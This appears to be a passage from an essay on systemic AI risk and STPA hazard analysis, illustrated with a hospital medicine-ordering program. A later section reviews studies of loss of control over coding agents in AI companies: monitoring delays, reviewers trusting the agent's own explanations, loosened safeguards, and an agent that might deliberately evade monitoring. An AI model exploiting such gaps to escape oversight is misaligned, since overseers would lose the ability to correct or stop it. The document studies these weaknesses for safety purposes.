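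Those are also the moments when an operator has the least time to check a recommendation. If the advice is nearly always right, operators may come to follow it automatically, making their decision a formality. If they stop to check it, they lose much of the speed. The safety of keeping a person in charge therefore depends on how much time and practice that person gets.

In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory paper, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) propose sorting uses of AI by what would happen if they went wrong. A program that writes energy reports for customers can run with little supervision, while one that disconnects equipment by itself may need a fallback, including manual control. They also warn that the grid is beginning to involve more decisions than people can process, and that operators may get used to not understanding the grid.

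The proposal is sensible, but the blackout shows that manual control can't always be the fallback. Automatic protection acts within fractions of a second, too fast for human operators to take over during a cascade. For such uses, the fallback would have to be a simpler automatic rule that doesn't depend on the AI, with manual control reserved for slower problems and for the restart.

Stewart and colleagues also found no widespread regulation of AI in the US electricity sector, and they expect standards to lag behind adoption. Large utilities can test products on their own equipment before using them, but small ones usually buy what a supplier offers and can't demand changes. Many small utilities could therefore end up with the same program and nobody who knows in detail how it works.

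### Could such failures become catastrophic?

The crash lasted 36 minutes. Power returned within 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade site Digital Substation. Some researchers nevertheless argue that AI failures could add up to a catastrophe from which societies would not recover.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the familiar one, a very capable AI system causes it in a single decisive event. In the other, which Kasirzadeh calls accumulative, many smaller harms such as cyberattacks, manipulation and economic shocks gradually weaken the institutions that would repair the damage. Eventually a disturbance that a healthy society would have survived causes a collapse.

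In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence over economies and governments without any accident. These institutions serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles, that dependence weakens. Companies and states that keep people in charge may lose out to those that don't. Losing influence in one area also makes losing it in others more likely. For example, firms that no longer need workers could use their wealth to shape the law.

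Sceptics can point to how well damaged systems recover. Kirilenko and colleagues think events like the Flash Crash shake investors' confidence for a while but probably have little effect on how well markets work. People also learn from failures. After the crash, US regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares, and PV Tech reports that ENTSO-E's panel made 23 recommendations.

Kasirzadeh and the sceptics disagree largely about whether repairs keep up with damage. Suppose each failure does 10 units of damage to a society's institutions, which collapse at 60 units. If the society repairs half of the accumulated damage before each new failure, the damage never exceeds 20 units. If it repairs only a tenth, the ninth failure causes the collapse, although it does no more damage than the first. Kasirzadeh's argument requires that repair be slow or that damage itself slow repair, while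 the sceptics' requires that failures stay far enough apart and that each one leave the means of recovery intact.

In both accidents the means of recovery stayed intact. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* records no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe's grid, apart from a brief one in a small area of France. Share prices recovered because investors still had money and believed the companies were worth about as much as they had been an hour earlier. These are good reasons to expect recovery from similar events, but two isolated failures can't show what would happen after many in quick succession.

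Hacker, Kasirzadeh and colleagues list four features of systemic risk: large scale, collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms, possible irreversibility, and complexity that lets failures spread. The blackout clearly had most of these, but the grid itself recovered within a day. The kind of catastrophe Kasirzadeh describes would have to be irreversible, and neither accident is evidence that fast cascades tend to become irreversible.

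Circuit breakers and manual fallback give less reason for optimism than recovery does. The trading pause in 2010 suited the failure that occurred, but Spain's defence plan did not suit the failure there. Engineers design safeguards mainly for failures they have seen or imagined, and a new kind of controller may fail in a new way. Sceptics who rely on safeguards must therefore assume that someone will find new kinds of failure while they are still small.

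None of this rebuts the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues, because in their scenario nothing breaks and there is no obvious moment to trigger a circuit breaker. Their argument assumes that AI will replace most human labour, that institutions care about people mainly because they need them, and that voters and governments will fail to stop the process while they still can. Records of blackouts and market crashes can't show whether any of these assumptions is true.

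Engineers can test the sceptics' premise about the means of recovery, at least for grids. Stewart and colleagues describe a mutual dependence in which data centres need the grid and utilities are beginning to run control software in data centres. Restarting a dead grid requires working communications and plants that can start without outside power. If the restart also required an AI program in a data centre without power, the blackout would have disabled part of the means of recovery. A utility can check for this dependence in advance by rehearsing a restart with such programs switched off.

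## Hazard analysis of a system that contains a learning controller

Engineers can find weaknesses before an accident by rehearsing a restart. They also look for weaknesses on paper, sometimes before the system is built, which is called hazard analysis. Older methods start from the system's parts. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list every component, the ways it could fail, and how each failure would affect the rest of the system. They then rank the failures by multiplying scores for severity, probability and detectability.

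This works well for pumps and valves, but some accidents happen even though every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected a landing. Unfolding the legs also triggered the sensors, so the software shut down the engines while the spacecraft was 40 metres above the surface.

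In another of their examples, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The device would have passed a test on one car in a car park, but cars on a ferry move with their engines off. The devices disabled all the company's cars on board, and the ferries couldn't unload until enough tow trucks arrived.

Leveson and Thomas point out that studying a system's parts separately works only if, among other conditions, no feedback loops connect them. A program that learns from the effects of its own decisions breaks this condition.

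### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP, treats safety as a property of the whole system, because it depends on how the parts interact. For instance, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart to be safe from one another, and inspecting a single aircraft can't show whether they will. STAMP calls such a requirement a safety constraint. Accidents happen when the system's controllers, which include people, programs and organisations, don't enforce its constraints.

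Analysts draw these controllers in a diagram called a control structure, with the most powerful at the top. Control actions, such as commands and budgets, go down, and feedback goes up. Each controller has a process model, which is its estimate of the state and behaviour of what it controls, and a rule for choosing its actions. The process model may be a pilot's mental picture or a program's stored data and fitted parameters.

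Missing feedback can make a process model wrong. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator didn't reproduce this, so the pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. Adding the missing movement was a better solution than fitting stronger pedals, which would have treated only the symptom.

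A data team updates a program's process model by retraining the program. In a data feedback loop, the program's own actions can make that model wrong even when no equipment has failed.

### A hospital's medicine store

STPA, the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, has four steps. Suppose a hospital uses a program to restock its central medicine store. The program learns from past withdrawals to predict how much of each medicine the wards will use, and it places standing daily orders with a wholesaler. A data team retrains it every month.

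The first step is to name the losses, which are outcomes that people with a stake in the system consider unacceptable:

- L1: A patient suffers harm.
- L2: The hospital wastes money on medicines that expire.
- L3: Patients elsewhere go without a medicine because this hospital holds too much of it.

The analysts then name the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss in the worst conditions:

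- H1: The store holds less of a medicine than patients need until the next delivery (L1).
- H2: The store holds more of a medicine than patients can use before it expires (L2, L3).

A low forecast is a possible cause of a hazard, so it is not on this list. Leveson and Thomas keep causes out of this step so that analysts don't settle on one explanation and overlook others. Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint. The store must always hold enough of each medicine to last until the next delivery, and never more than patients can use in time.

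The second step is to draw the control structure, shown here as a table:

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Hospital managers | Sets standards, inspects | Yearly report on spending and incidents |
| Hospital managers | Chief pharmacist, data team | Set budgets and targets | Monthly spending and forecast error |
| Chief pharmacist | Ordering program | Sets limits, overrides orders | Stock levels, expired medicines |
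| Data team | Ordering program | Retrains and replaces the model | Forecast error |
| Ordering program | Stock in the store | Starts, changes and stops orders | Stock levels, withdrawals |

The table already shows a flaw, which is that nobody gets feedback about medicines that a ward needed but didn't receive. If the store ran short, the managers' monthly report would look better, because spending would fall and the forecast error might fall too, as it did in the warehouse that learned from its own sales.

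The table also doesn't guarantee that anyone uses the powers it lists. The chief pharmacist can override an order, but may be too busy to look at it.

### Four kinds of unsafe order

The third step is to find control actions that would lead to a hazard. According to Leveson and Thomas, a control action can be unsafe in only four ways. For an antibiotic, the analysts might list these orders:

| Type | Unsafe order | Hazard |
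|---|---|---|
| Not given | The program places no order when the stock will run out before the next delivery | H1 |
| Wrongly given | The program orders 12 vials a day when patients need 16 | H1 |
| Wrongly given | The program orders a year's supply of vials that expire in three months | H2 |
| Mistimed | The program orders after the wholesaler's Friday deadline, when the stock won't last the weekend | H1 |
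| Stopped too soon | The program ends an increased order while an outbreak continues | H1 |
| Continued too long | The program keeps an increased order in place for weeks after the outbreak | H2 |

Every entry includes the circumstances, because an order for 12 vials is unsafe only when patients need more or can't use that many. The analysts keep an entry even if a safeguard exists, such as a pharmacist who would probably notice the unsafe order, because STPA is a worst-case analysis and the pharmacist could be away.

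The other controllers need the same analysis. The data team acts unsafely if it doesn't retrain the program after a new cancer ward opens, if it retrains on records from a shortage, or if it installs a new model just before a holiday, when nobody is there to check the orders.

### How a shortage can hide itself

In the fourth step, the analysts look for loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might occur. One such action is the order for 12 vials a day when patients need 16.

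1. Before an outbreak, 12 patients a day need the antibiotic, one vial each, and the program orders 12.
2. The outbreak raises the need to 16. The store is empty by the afternoon, and the log shows 12 withdrawals.
3. Doctors learn that the antibiotic often runs out, so they prescribe a less effective drug to six patients a day without asking the store. The wards now request only 10 vials.
4. The log shows 10 withdrawals a day and a growing surplus. After the next retraining, the program forecasts 10 and cuts the order.
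5. Once the surplus is gone, a day with unusually many requests empties the store again, and more doctors switch.

After the fourth step of this scenario, the forecast is right and the shelf isn't empty, but six of every 16 patients get the wrong drug. This loop is harder to detect than the one in the warehouse, where the stock sold out every day. Marking the days when the store ran out would not reveal the continuing shortage, because the doctors have adapted to it. The program also orders more of the substitute as its use rises, which makes the substitute even more convenient.

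In STPA's terms, the program's process model is wrong because the feedback it needs doesn't exist. Feedback can also be late, corrupted, or misread. A loss can occur even if the program orders the right amount, for example when the wholesaler delivers only half but the program counts the whole order as delivered. Leveson and Thomas describe this as a common flaw, in which a controller assumes that its previous action worked.

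An FMEA of the store would cover a crashed server, a broken barcode scanner and a late lorry. A careful analyst might add a low forecast to the list. But to score its probability and detectability, the analyst would probably consult the program's record of forecast errors, which looks excellent in this scenario.

### Rules for the store

The analysts can now derive more specific constraints:

1. The hospital logs every unmet need for a medicine, including each time a doctor prescribes a substitute because of a shortage.
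2. The store keeps a minimum stock of each essential medicine, which the chief pharmacist calculates from the number of patients who need it.
3. No retraining may cut an order by more than 10%, or to less than 80% of its level a year earlier, without the chief pharmacist's approval.
4. The pharmacist on duty may raise any order immediately, but only the chief pharmacist may let the stock fall below the minimum. The log records each override and the reason for it.

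The first rule includes substitutes because a log of requests that the store turned down would show four a day at the start of the outbreak and none once the doctors had adapted.

The minimum stock must not depend on withdrawals, or it would shrink along with them. If a delivery can take three days, the store needs 48 vials for 16 patients a day. A minimum based on the 10 withdrawals recorded each day would be only 30.

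The third rule needs both limits because small cuts compound. Ten monthly cuts of 10% would leave only 35% of the original order, which is the kind of drift Rasmussen described. The fourth rule guards against diffusion of responsibility, which Leveson and Thomas mention as a risk when several controllers share a process.

The analysts then repeat the steps, because a new rule can create a new hazard. If 50 hospitals respond to news of a shortage by raising their minimum stock by 200 vials each, wholesalers have to find 10,000 more vials. Hospitals that order late get none, which is loss L3. No single hospital can prevent this, so the regulator would need to coordinate the minimums.

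### Risk scores, sepsis alarms and missing feedback

Researchers have applied STPA to several machine learning systems. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, by Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, applies it to the scores that many US states use to estimate a patient's risk of misusing prescription drugs. Doctors and pharmacists see the score when they write or fill certain prescriptions. In an informal search, the researchers found that 27 states, counting the District of Columbia, relied on a machine learning score as a major part of their monitoring programmes.

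The states say their goal is to prevent addiction and overdose deaths. But Jatho and colleagues concluded that the score actually targets drug diversion, meaning illegal distribution or use for purposes the doctor didn't intend. A score could become better at predicting diversion while patients refused a prescription turn to something more dangerous. Overdose deaths rose while prescribing and diversion fell, but that doesn't show that the scores contributed, since the illegal drug supply also changed.

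Their diagram also showed a source of pressure on doctors. The system adds up the scores of each doctor's patients, so a doctor may turn away a high-risk patient to protect their own rating, even if the treatment is right for that patient. The patient may then disappear from the prescription records, and a later model would learn nothing about what happened to them.

A test of the score's accuracy would reveal neither problem, because it takes the target and the doctors' behaviour as given. Other researchers had already noticed the mismatch between goal and target. Jatho and colleagues claim only that the mismatch emerged in the first steps of STPA, whereas the earlier discovery took substantial research.

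STPA can identify false alarms as a danger, but counting them requires testing the model. Jatho and colleagues cite tests by Kilby (2021) on similar models. Of the patients with the highest 1% of scores, only 11% needed help, and they made up 37% of all the patients who did. Among 100,000 patients, flagging the top 1% would therefore mean 890 false alarms and about 190 missed patients out of the roughly 300 who needed help.

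In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) turned STPA into a guideline called PHASE for people without training in safety engineering. They developed it through three case studies: a Dutch program that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian program that learns how much insulin to give a diabetic patient, and programs that generate images from text.

In the sepsis case, the team preparing the data could take an unsafe action before the model exists by including measurements that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. Like the first Epic Sepsis Model, the program might then partly detect what doctors already suspect, and still do well in tests. The diagram also depends on hospital policy. The alarm is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but if they must follow it, the program partly controls them.

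In all three cases, feedback between teams was missing. Model developers often use data that another group collected for a different purpose, and they have no channel for reporting problems to that group. In the image case, the analyst responsible for safety gave requirements to a product manager, who passed them to the data scientists, but nobody reported back on whether the data met them. A test of the finished model might reveal harmful images but not which team could have prevented them.

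Rismani and colleagues checked their results against published research and with experts. These checks make the hazards plausible but don't show how often they occur or whether the guideline helps developers prevent them.

### Coding agents in AI companies

Two more recent papers apply these methods to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists ways AI could make each part of a control loop fail. It illustrates the list with an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

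Their list is a set of prompts for analysts, not a test of what model evaluations miss. It covers a simple loop and doesn't yet fully address systems with several AI agents, no single controller, or an AI that modifies its own training. These include many of the situations in which loops between controllers become a systemic risk.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) compared three methods on an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They used public documents to construct an example of a typical company, with automated monitoring, human review of new code and limits on what the agent may do.

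One of the three methods, STECA, is related to STPA but designed for early plans. It looks for gaps in a description of who controls what. In the companies' published safety frameworks and current laws, the researchers found four important tasks that no named person or team was assigned to carry out, including reporting incidents and pausing a deployment. The documents named someone who could expand the use of a model but nobody who could reduce it. The companies may well have assigned these tasks internally, so the finding covers only what outsiders can verify.

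Using STPA, the researchers found ways a correct decision could come too late. Staff might order the agent to stop only after it has done damage, because the company's procedure takes time or the warning is waiting in a queue. Monitoring in their scenario can lag by up to 30 minutes, so an agent that makes one change a minute could make 30 changes before anyone sees a warning about the first. Testing the model alone would not reveal this, because the delay is in the company's procedures.

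Their third method was FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method. It examines how ordinary variation in people's work can combine into an accident even if every safeguard operates as designed. Carlucci and colleagues found four patterns:

- Staff loosen several safeguards at once. They grant exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, and review more code in the same time.
- The company installs a more capable model overnight, but the monitoring remains adjusted to the old one.
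- The agent's code gradually fills the company's software, including the tests and examples against which staff judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, so they tend to confirm what it meant to do instead of judging the code independently.

Suppose harmful changes have to get past four independent safeguards, each of which misses 10% of them. Then 0.01% get through. If pressure to work faster raises each miss rate to 30%, the share that gets through rises 81-fold, to 0.81%. Someone who checks a single safeguard sees its miss rate triple and may not realise how much the whole system has weakened. The reviewers' reliance on the agent's explanations makes this worse, because the safeguards are then no longer independent.

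When a coding agent's work fills the software, it creates a feedback loop without retraining, because the agent reads existing code before writing more. If the agent repeatedly makes the same mistake, the mistake spreads into the tests meant to catch it, and later versions of the code look normal by comparison.

None of these patterns requires an agent that tries to escape control, so they are relevant to ordinary systems. FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it would need changes to deal with an agent that deliberately evades monitoring. It also usually assumes that technology behaves much more consistently than people, an assumption that Carlucci and colleagues had to drop.

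The analysis can help a company decide where to look for these problems, but the researchers have not confirmed that any of them occurs in a real company. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but this analysis used only descriptions of how people are supposed to work.

### Comparisons with other methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in every evaluation that compared STPA with older methods, STPA found all the causes of accidents that those methods found and many more. They also report that it took less time and money.

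An earlier comparison does not support the first part of this claim. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, used both methods on a car system that warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't react. They found 22 hazards with STPA and 21 with FMEA. Their diagram shows 13 hazards found by both methods, nine found only by STPA, and eight found only by FMEA. Their detailed table instead leaves 11 STPA hazards without an FMEA match, because it matches two of the other STPA hazards to two FMEA hazards each.

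By either count, an engineer who used only STPA would have missed eight hazards. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication problems, but FMEA was about as good at finding software hazards. Neither method found human errors, perhaps because the system involves little human input. The study covers only one system, and some of the differences may come from the analysts rather than the methods. Still, the results are a good reason to use STPA alongside FMEA.

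*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and Hulme) compared STPA, FRAM and two other methods against an expert's list of the risks in an invented workplace. STPA performed best overall, with the highest share of correct findings and the second-lowest rate of false alarms. But a different person applied each method, so the result may partly reflect differences in the analysts' skill.

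Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, tested whether analysts got consistent results when they repeated an analysis. Of the three methods, analysts identified the most risks with STPA, but its consistency and accuracy were only weak to moderate, so a long list of hazards does not prove that the analysis is good. No method was significantly better than the others.

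CAST, STAMP's method for investigating accidents, has a similar problem. Hulme's *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* compared CAST and two other methods with an expert analysis and found that none reached satisfactory accuracy.

### The analyst's judgement and the cost of the work

Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards, but reply that every such method relies on judgement and that STPA at least makes the judgements visible. In the medicine store, for example, anyone can see that the analysts included patients at other hospitals among the losses, and can object if they disagree. This is a real advantage, but readers can check only what the analysts wrote down, so it doesn't help with hazards that nobody thought of.

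Jatho and colleagues think STPA depends more on the team's expertise than conventional safety analysis does. Their own team included a sociologist, whose contribution they valued in both case studies. A team of programmers might never have considered how a doctor reacts to a rating.

Using several analysts may help. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation*, a study of a related method, found that individual participants did poorly but their combined results were significantly more accurate. If each of three analysts independently finds half the hazards, together they find 87.5% on average. The gain is smaller if they have the same training and overlook the same things.

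Few software companies could assemble such a team for every product. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes STPA as too slow and too dependent on experts for most software development. Leveson and Thomas's claim about cost may still hold, because an aircraft manufacturer compares STPA with other thorough analyses, whereas a phone app developer usually compares it with doing no hazard analysis.

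Hong and colleagues propose using a language model for much of the analysis, and tried this with GPT-4o on an app that recommends hiking trails. With the model's help, they listed 20 groups with a stake in the app, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, including some they say they would not have anticipated. One was that the app might send hikers to ecologically sensitive areas or recommend a trail in dangerous conditions. Identifying the hazards for all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

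The researchers then merged the hazards into 50 and designed safeguards for three of them. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about 10 hazards at this stage, because a long list makes it hard to see what is missing. Listing hazards took much less work with the language model, but people still had to decide which ones mattered. Carlucci and colleagues, who also used language models to suggest scenarios, warn that this can skew which scenarios analysts consider. If many companies use the same model for their safety analyses, they may all overlook the same hazards.

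### Danger without a number

STPA doesn't estimate how likely a loss is, so a hospital that can afford only one of the four rules for its medicine store can't use the analysis to find out which prevents the most harm. The hospital can rank losses by importance, so that a rule that protects patients comes before one that saves money, but the ranking doesn't settle the choice if several rules protect patients.

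Leveson and Thomas reply that calculating the probability of a failure makes sense for parts that fail at random, which software and people don't. The medicine program orders too little whenever its records omit part of the need, not with some fixed probability. Precise estimates can also give false comfort. One manufacturer calculated that its aircraft batteries would release gas once in 10 million flight hours, but two of them malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

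Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings. They argue that a ranking based on public documents would look more exact than the evidence allows, and leave the task to companies with records of incidents and reviews. Their choice seems reasonable for loss of control, for which there is no record of catastrophes. It is less convincing for a medicine store, where staff could learn a good deal about the size of the problem by counting unmet needs for a month. Staff can use STPA to decide what to count, then use the count to help decide which rule to adopt first.

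### A fixed diagram of a changing program

A control structure shows the system at one point in time, but a learning program changes with every retraining. Rismani and colleagues reply that analysts can add such changes to the diagram, for example as a new process model or different control actions, and repeat the analysis as the system develops. In a second case study, on facial recognition in criminal investigations, Jatho and colleagues treated the developers as controllers too, so that choices about data, models and monitoring became control actions that could be unsafe.

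The medicine store's table does the same with the data team. Its list of unsafe orders also doesn't depend on how the program learns. Ordering 12 vials when patients need 16 is dangerous whether the cause is a programming error, hidden demand or a program that has learned to order little because small orders make sales easier to predict. A constraint on the orders, such as a minimum stock, therefore protects against causes that the analysts didn't foresee.

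A hazard analysis doesn't cover kinds of action that the program gains later. If a hospital lets the program that supplies its wards start choosing substitutes by itself, the old list of unsafe actions won't include unsafe substitutions. Someone has to notice the change and decide that it requires a new analysis. The hospital could remove the need for that decision by requiring a new analysis whenever the program gains a new power, starts to receive different data or supplies a new ward.

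Gradual changes are harder to catch because no single day's change prompts a new analysis. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies regularly report figures such as the time between an alert and a response, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Some of these figures could help an attacker, so they suggest publishing only summaries and giving the full data to an auditor. For the medicine store, the equivalents would be the number of substitutes, the number of overrides, and the difference between the current order and the order a year earlier.

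### Whether it prevents accidents

These studies measure how many hazards analysts find or how closely their lists match an expert's. None compares accidents in systems that had an STPA analysis with accidents in similar systems that didn't. The closest evidence comes from Leveson and Thomas, who mention evaluations in which analysts studied a system without knowing that it had already had an accident. They say only the analysts using STPA found the cause. Finding the cause of a real accident is a much better test than counting hazards, but Leveson and Thomas give no details of these cases in their introduction, and they are leading advocates of the method.

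Better evidence is hard to get for aircraft or power grids, because serious accidents are so rare that researchers would have to follow many systems for years. Hospital medicine stores would be easier to study, because shortages are frequent enough to count and many hospitals have similar stores. Researchers could randomly choose half of a group of hospitals to carry out STPA and adopt the resulting rules, then compare how often patients in each half go without the medicine they need. All the hospitals would have to log unmet needs the same way from the start, or those with better logs would appear to have more shortages.
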